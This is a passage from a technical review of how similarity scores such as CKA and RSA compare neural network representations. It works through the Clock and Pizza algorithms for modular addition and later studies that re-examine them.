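where $d_r$ is the width of that layer. The factors multiply, so depth matters a great deal. With five layers that each double a mismatch, a layer of 500 neurons and a required accuracy of 0.9, the final mismatch must be below about 0.05 for the bound to guarantee that half of the neurons match. These numbers are invented, since the paper does not calculate the constants for any real architecture. As supporting evidence it points to experiments by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers trained from different starting weights, in which the layers were close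 to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity and came apart after it. That pattern is consistent with zippering but doesn't test whether the networks were minimal.

The theory supports weaker claims about RSA and CKA, because duplicated features can change the raw scores even when every neuron has a match. *Contravariance Theory* draws on an earlier version of work by Theiss and colleagues and, like them, divides the RSM into a core that the task determines and a remainder that can dominate the raw score. It proposes ways to remove the remainder before comparing. It also proves that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good match by rotation and scaling, and hence weak alignment. Under the theory's assumptions, near-perfect CKA at two adjacent layers would therefore be evidence of matching neurons, while a low CKA would show very little. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion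 that the choice of similarity score hardly matters for hard tasks. That suggestion fits linear regression, which can discount duplicates, much better than it fits uncorrected RSA or CKA.

*Contravariance Theory* predicts that regression, because it ignores duplication, should track the behaviour of well-trained networks more closely than raw RSA or CKA do. Bo and colleagues found the opposite across a collection of models. *Contravariance Theory* attributes this result to the many models in that collection with random filters and low performance, which are outside the theory's scope. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison restricted to models that perform well.

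Theiss and colleagues respond to the 2024 version of the principle. They argue that a hard task narrows the set of solutions only if network size stays fixed. In practice, developers build larger networks for harder tasks, and the added neurons allow new ways to add, duplicate and scale features. The range of possible geometries then need not shrink, so task difficulty alone cannot explain why trained networks resemble one another. Some further constraint, such as a preference for small weights, must be part of the explanation.

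The two positions are largely compatible mathematically. Theiss and colleagues prove that essential features survive every symmetry they consider, which is close to what strong alignment predicts for used neurons. Both sides accept that redundant features can dominate a raw RSA score, but they disagree about how much redundancy real networks contain. *Contravariance Theory* argues that a network can have far more weights than it needs while still using most of the neurons in each layer. It points out that enlarging language models continues to reduce their error, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. It presents this as an expectation and leaves the measurement to experiments that prune neurons or retrain networks with narrower layers.

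Until someone makes those measurements, researchers cannot determine how a particular pair of trained networks compares from either the theorems about alignment or the constructions in which alignment fails. Small networks can be examined directly. The XOR solutions use the minimum number of neurons and came from ordinary training, yet they fall into two families with almost unrelated geometry. XOR is a very easy task, so under contravariance we would expect it to have several solutions. A harder task with a known answer would be more informative, if researchers could also work out how each network reaches that answer.

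## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

Addition modulo *p* is harder than XOR, and researchers have studied the internals of many networks that perform it. The task is to add two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1, and keep the remainder after division by *p*. On a clock face, where *p* is 12, 9 + 5 = 2. A network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about numerical order, and learns a vector for it, called an embedding. It then calculates a score, or logit, for each candidate answer *c* and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

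Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers, the type of network used in language models, learn embeddings that lie on circles:

$$E_a=(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. If *k* is 1, consecutive numbers sit side by side, and if *k* is 5, each number sits five places further round than the one before it. When *p* is prime, every frequency spaces the numbers evenly, and only their order depends on *k*. A network usually has several circles, in separate directions of its embedding space.

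Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with circular embeddings can add by two different algorithms. The Clock is their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and the Pizza is a new one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since disputed, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the trained networks differ in this way. The two algorithms are still mathematically distinct, so they can be used to test similarity scores on mechanisms that are known exactly.

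### The two algorithms step by step

The Clock adds the angles of the two embeddings, using the standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

These two numbers are the coordinates of a point on the circle, at the position of the sum. The last step takes the dot product of this point with $(\cos w_kc,\sin w_kc)$ for every candidate *c*:

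$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc}=\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

To add 9 and 5 modulo 12 with *k* = 1, the Clock places 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°, so the embeddings are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60°, the position of 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 1 and 3, are 0.87.

Each identity multiplies a component of one embedding by a component of the other. Layers of ReLU neurons cannot directly multiply two inputs, but a transformer's attention mechanism can, because it combines vectors using weights that depend on the input.

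The Pizza begins with the same embeddings but averages them:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The average lies inside the circle. It points at half the angle of the sum, or in the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

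To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle of the average. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about direction, because opposite directions differ by 180° and so have the same double. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values are enough for this, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for every angle *t*. If (*x*, *y*) is the average, the doubled vector is approximately

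$$\alpha=|x|-|y|,\qquad \beta=\frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}$$

A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The final dot product with $(\cos w_kc,\sin w_kc)$ then gives, to a good approximation,

$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc}=\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

For 9 + 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The version with absolute values gives α = 0.18 and β = 0.35, a vector at about 63° rather than 60°, but 2 is still the nearest of the twelve positions.

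The Clock's answer depends only on the angles of the two embeddings, while the Pizza's also depends on their relative lengths. Suppose an experimenter doubles the length of the embedding of 9 without changing its direction. The Clock's vector also doubles in length but stays at 60°, so the answer is still 2. The Pizza's average moves towards the embedding of 9, to (−0.43, −0.75), which lies at 240°. Doubling that angle gives 120°, so the answer becomes 4.

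### Opposite points and several circles

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because the average of every such pair is the centre. On a clock face, 9 + 3 should give 0 and 8 + 2 should give 10, but both pairs have the same average. In the formula, the factor that depends on *a* − *b* is zero, so every candidate gets the same logit. If *p* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be small. For *p* = 59, its smallest value is about 0.03, so slight noise can change the answer.

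A second circle with another frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so different pairs end up opposite each other. For example, numbers that are 26 apart modulo 59 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. If a network adds the logits from all three circles, the other two determine the answer for this pair.

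Using several circles also helps the Clock, although it handles opposite points correctly. With one circle and *p* = 59, the correct answer's logit is only 0.006 higher than the next highest. Adding the logits for frequencies 3, 17 and 44 increases this margin to 1.06, because the three waves peak together only at the correct answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

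Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy, which they call an accompanying pizza. This is an extra circle with twice the frequency of the main one. At the doubled frequency, the average of the embeddings is

$$\cos w_k(a-b)\,\big(\cos w_k(a+b),\ \sin w_k(a+b)\big)$$

The average at the doubled frequency already lies along the angle of the sum, so no absolute value is necessary. When two numbers are opposite each other on the main circle, the first cosine is −1, and reversing the vector gives the correct direction at full strength. On the clock face, doubling the frequency puts both 9 and 3 at 180°, and reversing their average gives 0°, the position of 0. It puts both 8 and 2 at 120°, and reversing their average gives 300°, the position of 10.

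### Evidence from two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained two types of one-layer transformer on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. Model A had constant attention weights, so it could only add the two embeddings before passing the sum to a ReLU layer. Model B had normal attention. Both models learned circular embeddings and answered the held-out pairs correctly.

They first measured gradient symmetricity, which is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over a random sample of inputs and candidate answers. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are identical, so the ideal Pizza scores 100 per cent. In the ideal Clock, the similarity for a given pair is $\cos w_k(a-b)$, which averages to zero. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. Model A therefore cannot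 be a Clock. Model B is not a pure Pizza, but its gradients are more symmetric than those of an ideal Clock.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the logit $L_{a,b}$ that the network gives to the correct answer. In the Pizza, this logit depends on the difference between the inputs. The measure compares the spread among pairs that have the same difference *d* with the spread among all pairs:

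$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \mathrm{std}_a\,(L_{a,a+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{a,b}\,(L_{a,b})}$$

Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. A single ideal Pizza circle gives zero. The ideal Clock has no defined value, because its correct logit is always 1, so both spreads in the ratio are zero. A high value therefore shows only that the variation in the correct logits has little to do with the difference between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model B, the correct logits depended on *a* + *b*, which the Clock formula does not predict. They suggest that the last step is imperfect when only one circle remains.

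Isolating a circle means replacing the embeddings with their projection onto two principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, Model A was correct on 32.8 per cent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With the first six components, which hold three circles, Model A reached 91.4 per cent and Model B 100 per cent.

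Zhong and colleagues then compared the logits from each isolated circle in Model A with the two formulas:

| Frequency of the circle in Model A | Variance explained by the Clock formula | Variance explained by the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The Clock formula can explain 75 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits without Model A being partly a Clock, because the two formulas produce similar outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in the other's logits. The evidence that Model A is a Pizza is the additional 24 percentage points of variance that only the Pizza formula explains.

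Model A also had three accompanying circles. Removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 per cent, and alone they reached 16.7 per cent. The 99.7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 91.4 per cent for the first six components if both describe the same three main circles. The accompanying circles mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs, or passes through the training data, removing one of them from a similar network reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form to compensate for the main circles' weak pairs, and that weight decay later makes them largely redundant.

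This evidence covers the embeddings and the logits more closely than the steps between them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues treated the ReLU layer as a black box, listing its outputs for all inputs to confirm that it doubles the angle. They did look inside one related network without attention, where 44 neurons served the first circle. As the angle *t* of the summed embeddings varied, the combined output of these neurons closely followed 8 cos(2*t* + 2), which doubles the angle and adds a fixed shift.

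### Attention strength and width

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously. They replaced the attention matrix *M* with

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where *J* is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives Model A's architecture and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. They trained many one-layer transformers with rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, first at a width of 128 (the number of components in each embedding) and then at widths from 32 to 512.

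Most networks with circular embeddings had the symmetric gradients and low distance irrelevance of the Pizza at low attention rates, and resembled the Clock at high rates. The attention rate at which networks switched from Pizza to Clock rose roughly linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight is a single number regardless of how many dimensions the vectors have.

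Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a transformer of width 1,024 with normal attention that met their criteria for a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent. Another network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. Some networks had intermediate values on both measures, and the researchers think these networks may apply the Clock algorithm to some circles and the Pizza algorithm to others.

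How a network combined its two embeddings also mattered. Among simple networks without attention, those that added the embeddings were more Pizza-like with two layers before the readout than with one. Networks that concatenated the embeddings had high distance irrelevance and often no circles.

The comparison of attention rates excludes most of the networks that learned the task. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings circular enough to include, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for transformers with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms that use them for later study. Their results show how attention and width affect whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, but not how common either algorithm is among all networks that can add modulo 59.

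### Similarity scores at each step

The scores below were calculated for this report from the idealised formulas, not measured on trained networks. They compare a Clock and a Pizza, each with one circle at the same frequency, over all *p*² pairs of inputs, where *p* is an odd prime. Every column of activations then has a mean of zero, so the formulas for CKA and the other scores apply directly.

At the embeddings, the two networks are identical, and every score is 1.

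After the next step, the Clock has computed the point $(\cos w_k(a+b),\sin w_k(a+b))$ and the Pizza has computed the average of the embeddings. For any fixed *a*, $\cos w_k(a+b)$ averages to zero as *b* runs through all its values, so its product with $\cos w_ka$ also averages to zero. The same holds for every other pair of terms, one from each network. The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ in the numerator of CKA is therefore zero, and so is CKA.

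At the last hidden step, the Clock still has the same point *X*, and the Pizza has *Y* = *rX*, where $r=|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. Because *p* is odd, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* vary independently over the full set of pairs, so *r* is independent of *X*. The average of *r* is very close to 2/π, and the average of *r*² is 1/2. If *n* is the number of pairs and *I* the two-by-two identity matrix,

$$\frac{X^{\top}X}{n}=\frac12 I,\qquad \frac{Y^{\top}Y}{n}=\frac14 I,\qquad \frac{Y^{\top}X}{n}\approx\frac1\pi I$$

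The squared Frobenius norm of *I* is 2, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2/\pi^2}{(\sqrt2/2)(\sqrt2/4)}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx0.81$$

The other scores follow from the same averages:

| Clock layer | Pizza layer | CKA | RSA, squared distances | Linear predictivity | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Point at the sum | Average of the embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
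| Point at the sum | Doubled vector | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

CKA at the last step equals the overlap that Sager and colleagues found between the artificial logits. The two match because the logits are dot products of the hidden vector with evenly spaced points on a circle, and this readout preserves inner products up to an overall scale.

One pair of algorithms can therefore score 1, 0 or 0.81, depending on which layers a researcher compares. The score of 1 reflects only the shared starting point. Steps within a single algorithm can also score 0, so a 0 doesn't by itself show that two algorithms differ. The Pizza's average has a CKA of 0 with its own doubled vector, and the Clock's embeddings have a CKA of 0 with its own point at the sum. Linear scores treat an angle and its double as unrelated, even though the first determines the second. A researcher who compared only the last hidden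 layers would find 0.81 and might conclude that the networks work alike. The remaining difference is the length of the Pizza's vector, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

Adding circles does not change the 0.81 so long as both networks use the same frequencies with equal weight.

### Two Clocks with different frequencies

Now consider two networks that both use the Clock, with one circle each, but at frequencies *j* and *k*. The frequencies are different and do not add up to *p*, since such a pair would give mirror images of the same circle. The comparison here is between the *p* embedding vectors, one for each number. Waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle:

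$$\sum_{a=0}^{p-1}\cos w_ja\,\cos w_ka=0$$

The same is true if either cosine is replaced by a sine, so $Y^{\top}X$ is zero and CKA is 0.

RSA needs the distances. The squared distance between the embeddings of *a* and *a*′ at frequency *k* is $2-2\cos w_k(a-a')$, so correlating the two RDMs amounts to correlating the cosines for the differences 1 to *p* − 1. Over a whole cycle the cosines sum to zero, and leaving out the difference 0, where the cosine is 1, makes the sum −1. In the same way, the squares sum to *p*/2 − 1 and the products of the two frequencies sum to −1. Correcting for the means gives

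$$\mathrm{RSA}=\frac{-1-\frac{1}{p-1}}{\frac p2-1-\frac1{p-1}}=-\frac{2}{p-3}$$

For *p* = 59 this is about −0.04.

The two networks carry out the same steps and predict the same answer for every pair, even though they are unrelated by these scores. They also respond alike to interchange interventions. If an experimenter overwrites the point at the sum with its value from another pair of inputs, each network gives the answer for that other pair. The frequency affects only which number occupies which position on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remove this difference by relabelling the inputs, multiplying both by a constant modulo *p* so that neurons with different frequencies line up. If the second network receives inputs relabelled this way, its embeddings match the first network's exactly, and CKA rises from 0 to 1.

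The two networks give the highest logit to the same answer, but their logits for the other candidates are uncorrelated. If all the logits count as the output, the networks compute different functions by the same algorithm.

With more circles, the score depends on how many frequencies the networks have in common. Suppose each network has *m* circles of equal size and *s* of the frequencies appear in both. Each circle contributes two independent directions of equal variance, so $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are both *n*/2 times an identity matrix of size 2*m*. The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ has 2*s* entries equal to *n*/2, one for each shared direction, and zeros elsewhere. The factors of *n*/2 cancel:

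$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt{2m}\,\sqrt{2m}}=\frac sm$$

If the networks have different numbers of circles, $m_1$ and $m_2$, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{m_1m_2}$. Two Clocks that share four of their five frequencies score 0.80, slightly less than a Clock and a Pizza that share all their frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights settled on different frequencies, but that every network that had trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the same algorithm. To support this claim, they removed frequencies from the main network and from four others with different starting weights. Removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, while removing all the others improved it.

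Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of five networks trained to add modulo 109, so the formula can be applied to real networks. Seven of the ten pairs have no frequency in common, so their idealised CKA is 0. One pair shares the frequencies 8, 32 and 41, which gives 0.67, and the other two pairs share one frequency each, which gives 0.25 and 0.22. The calculation assumes equal circles, which real networks only approximate, but it shows how much the score could vary among networks that Nanda and colleagues assign to one algorithm.

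Sager and colleagues measured CKA directly, on networks with two hidden layers trained to add modulo 31. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average CKA of 0.57 at the first hidden layer. With a modified training rule that spreads the computation over more neurons, the average was 0.74. They judge that both groups use the same periodic algorithm. The formula for shared frequencies can account for much of the gap. Addition modulo 31 has only 15 distinct frequencies, and the ordinary networks needed about seven of them to keep 95 per cent of their test accuracy, while the modified ones needed about ten. If each network drew its frequencies at random and weighted them equally, the expected CKA would be about 0.45 for the ordinary networks and 0.67 for the modified ones. Both estimates are somewhat low, but they are correctly higher for the modified networks, without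 assuming any difference in algorithm.

The judgement that these networks share an algorithm is itself uncertain. The ideal Clock terms explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the ordinary networks' logits and 42 per cent in the modified ones', although the fitted terms alone classified every held-out pair correctly. Adding the Pizza terms to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits. Sager and colleagues also relied on distance irrelevance, which exceeded 0.97 in every network, so their conclusion depends partly on how well that measure separates the two algorithms.

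## The re-examination of the Clock and Pizza networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that transformers with ordinary attention and transformers with constant attention use the same algorithm to add. If they are right, the two types do not show the contrast that Zhong and colleagues drew between Clock and Pizza. That contrast had served as a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar internal solutions.

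The case rests largely on geometry. In the workshop abstract *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the two circuits have equivalent geometry and topology and "are thus equivalent representations". The full paper, first released in December 2025, goes further and concludes that the networks implement the same algorithm. The version published at ICLR 2026 has almost the same abstract.

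### Neurons that add two cosines

The argument starts with the first ReLU layer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that its neurons are "simple neurons". The preactivation of a simple neuron is a cosine in *a* plus a cosine in *b*, both with the same frequency:

$$N(a,b)=\cos(w_ka+\phi_L)+\cos(w_kb+\phi_R)$$

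The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine where each cosine peaks. In an ideal Clock, attention has already multiplied the embeddings together, so a neuron would receive $\cos(w_k(a+b)+\phi)$ instead. When *a* varies and *b* stays fixed, both types of neuron trace a single cosine. Changing *b* moves the simple neuron's curve up or down but shifts the Clock neuron's curve sideways.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that the simple-neuron model fits the first layer of both types of transformer, across random starting weights, depths and training settings. Cosines in *a* + *b*, which they call second-order terms, appear in deeper layers and in the logits. They contrast this with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who described all the neurons with second-order terms. Where researchers measure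 matters, because applying a ReLU to a sum of two cosines produces second-order terms.

### How the phases produce a disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the first-layer neurons by frequency. For each group, every pair of inputs gives a point whose coordinates are the preactivations of the neurons in that group, so there are *p*² points in total. They prove that, with probability one, these points lie on a disc if $\phi_L=\phi_R$ in every neuron, and on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the two phases are independent. The theorem assumes that the phases come from a continuous range of values.

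The proof expands the cosines. When both phases of neuron *i* equal $\phi_i$,

$$N_i=(\cos w_ka+\cos w_kb)\cos\phi_i-(\sin w_ka+\sin w_kb)\sin\phi_i$$

Every neuron is therefore a weighted sum of the same two quantities, and the table of preactivations has rank 2. The two quantities are the coordinates of $E_a+E_b$, which is twice the average that the Pizza uses. When the phases are independent,

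$$N_i=\cos w_ka\cos\phi_{L,i}-\sin w_ka\sin\phi_{L,i}+\cos w_kb\cos\phi_{R,i}-\sin w_kb\sin\phi_{R,i}$$

The four coordinates of the two embeddings now contribute separately. Because the phases are random, the table has rank 4 with probability 1 if the group has at least four neurons. Each embedding lies on its own circle, and the two independent circles together form a torus.

Adding the two halves of a torus point gives a disc point, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use this relationship to treat the shapes as members of one family. But the projection loses information. The clock-face pairs 9 + 3 and 8 + 2, which the Pizza can't distinguish, have different torus points, (0, −1, 0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0.5, 0.87), but the same disc point, (0, 0). CKA between an ideal disc and an ideal torus is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, but one can't tell from this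 value that the disc fails to separate these pairs.

Trained neurons can also fall between the two cases. If $\delta=(\phi_L-\phi_R)/2$ is half the gap between a neuron's phases and $\psi$ is their average, then

$$N(a,b)=2\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}2+\delta\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}2+\psi\right)$$

When the phases are equal, the first factor is zero for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the neuron doesn't respond to them. When the phases differ by 60 degrees, this factor reaches half its maximum for the same pairs. A modest departure from the disc can therefore help the network on the inputs where the Pizza is weakest.

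### Evidence from trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare four architectures trained to add modulo 59. Two are the transformers with constant and ordinary attention. The other two are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of ReLU layers without attention. One MLP receives the sum of the two embeddings, and the other receives them concatenated, so it can weight each separately.

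The researchers find the pair (*a*, *b*) that most activates each neuron in networks with one hidden layer. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal, where *a* = *b*. An ideal Clock neuron peaks equally at every pair with a certain sum, so its maximum could fall far from the diagonal. In the adding MLP and both transformers, the peaks cluster around the diagonal, with some spread in the transformers. In the concatenating MLP, they scatter widely.

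The researchers compare these distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between the two types of transformer is 0.0237 when the researchers locate neurons by peak activation and 0.0181 when they use the centre of mass. An appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparisons and does not explain the difference. By peak activation, the adding MLP is 0.10 from the constant-attention transformers and 0.12 from those with ordinary attention, while the concatenating MLP is 0.20 and 0.17 from them, respectively. The two types of transformer are clearly the closest pair, though the difference between their distributions is still statistically significant.

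The paper is inconsistent about the number of networks. Its main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while two appendices describe 703 of each, which would make 2,812. A total of 703 would require groups of unequal size, since 703 isn't divisible by four. The appendices are more specific, but they don't settle which count is correct.

For deeper networks, the researchers count holes. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Persistent homology estimates these counts from a cloud of points by linking points over increasing distances and recording which holes survive over a wide range. The researchers applied it to networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 sets of starting weights for each:

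| Architecture | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding MLP | mostly disc | disc or circle |
| Constant attention | mostly disc | disc or circle |
| Ordinary attention | mostly disc | disc or circle, with fewer discs |
| Concatenating MLP | torus | circle |

Plots of the principal components agree with these counts. At the logits, the adding MLP and both transformers form a ring of uneven radius, because the size of their logits depends on *a* − *b*. The concatenating MLP's ring is closer to a true circle. The method sometimes labels the logits a disc because it misses a small central hole, an error that the researchers confirmed in every case they checked by hand. A line segment and a solid ball have the same counts as a disc, so identifying a disc also requires the rank and the plots.

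A third-party summary of the conference paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues lists CKA scores between the first layer and three ideal shapes:

| Architecture | Disc | Torus | Clock circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding MLP | 0.998 | 0.706 | about 0 |
| Constant attention | 0.988 | 0.699 | about 0 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 |
| Concatenating MLP | 0.707 | 0.994 | about 0 |

The values near 0.71 agree with the calculation for an ideal disc and torus. If the summary is accurate, transformers with ordinary attention do not pass their ReLU layer the point representing the sum that an ideal Clock would. This is strong evidence against the original description of these transformers' first steps.

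The score of 0.974 does not rule out a smaller component that affects the answer, because CKA gives little weight to directions with less variance. If the preactivations included a plane unrelated to the disc, with a quarter of the disc's variance, their CKA with the disc would still be 0.97. The torus score suggests that any such plane does not encode the difference between the embeddings, since a plane that did would raise CKA with the torus to about 0.86.

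The researchers themselves report some of this additional structure in transformers with ordinary attention, where a few first-layer neurons combine the usual cosines with a second-order term. The researchers conclude that attention acts as a nonlinearity too weak for every neuron to learn such a term. The multiplication that defines the Clock is therefore present in a weak form, but the geometry does not show how much the answer depends on it.

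### How the ReLU layer turns the disc into an answer

A disc holds half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how a ReLU layer does this in transformers with constant attention. In a group with frequency *k*, neuron *i* receives a cosine of $w_k(a+b)/2$ with phase $\phi_i$. Its output weight for candidate *c* is a cosine of $w_kc$ with phase $2\phi_i$. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

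$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}2+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac23\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The doubled output phase doubles the angle. A ReLU turns a cosine into a mixture of waves, including one that completes two cycles for each cycle of the original. The output weights also complete two cycles as $\phi$ goes round the circle, so this wave remains and the others cancel. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The same factor, $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, multiplies every rectangle, so the result is the Pizza formula.

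In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the 512 neurons used four frequencies. Output phase was almost a linear function of input phase ($R^2$ above 0.99), and the relative error of the integral approximation was between 3 and 5 per cent. The researchers also proved upper bounds on the error of between 48 and 70 per cent, using a calculation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons and which does not require running all the input pairs. The bounds are loose, but they are guaranteed to hold for every input.

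They then examined 151 networks with different starting weights. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of these, 78 had an $R^2$ above 0.9 for phase doubling at every key frequency, and the approximation errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. The explanation holds for many networks but not all. Because every network in the study had constant attention, the results do not show that networks with ordinary attention use the same method.

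The study also found a mismatch between the network's intermediate steps and its output. In the main network, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent. When the researchers isolated the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. They attribute the difference to a secondary frequency in most neurons, twice the main one, which adds a term proportional to $-\cos w_k(a-b)\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ to the logits. Like an accompanying pizza, this term helps most when the two inputs are opposite each other.

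A Fourier series shows why this makes the output resemble a Clock's:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}2\right|=\frac2\pi+\frac4{3\pi}\cos w_k(a-b)-\cdots$$

The secondary term subtracts from the largest wave, leaving a nearly constant factor. If this term removed nine-tenths of that wave, the Clock formula would explain about 99 per cent of the variance and the Pizza formula about 85 per cent. Both figures are close to the measured values. A network can therefore use the Pizza's steps and produce almost exactly the Clock's logits.

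The same calculation extends to neurons whose two phases differ. McCracken and colleagues model the output phase of a simple neuron as $\phi_L+\phi_R$, which equals $2\phi$ when the phases are equal. If the average phases are evenly spread whatever the gap between the two, summing over neurons gives logits proportional to

$$G(a-b)\cos w_k(a+b-c),\qquad G(a-b)=\text{average over }i\text{ of }\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}2+\delta_i\right)\right|$$

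When every $\delta_i$ is zero, this is the Pizza formula. When the gaps are spread evenly around the whole circle, *G* is constant at $2/\pi$ and the result is the Clock formula. When they are spread evenly between −60 and 60 degrees, *G* varies between 0.26 and 0.95. One ReLU mechanism can therefore produce either formula, or something in between, without multiplication in the attention layer. This supports the unification claim beyond what the shared shapes alone can show, because it describes the steps from the preactivations to the logits.

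### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues describe all of these networks as instances of a more abstract algorithm. The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem splits a modular problem into smaller ones. If the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine a number. The numbers with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

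A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets. These are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. The step between neighbours on that circle is the number *d* for which *kd* leaves remainder 1. For frequency 17 the step is 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. For 9 + 5 = 14, taking two steps in each direction at the three main frequencies of Zhong and colleagues' Model A gives:

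| Frequency | Approximate coset around 14 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 |
| 3 | 33, 53, 14, 34, 54 |
| 44 | 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 |

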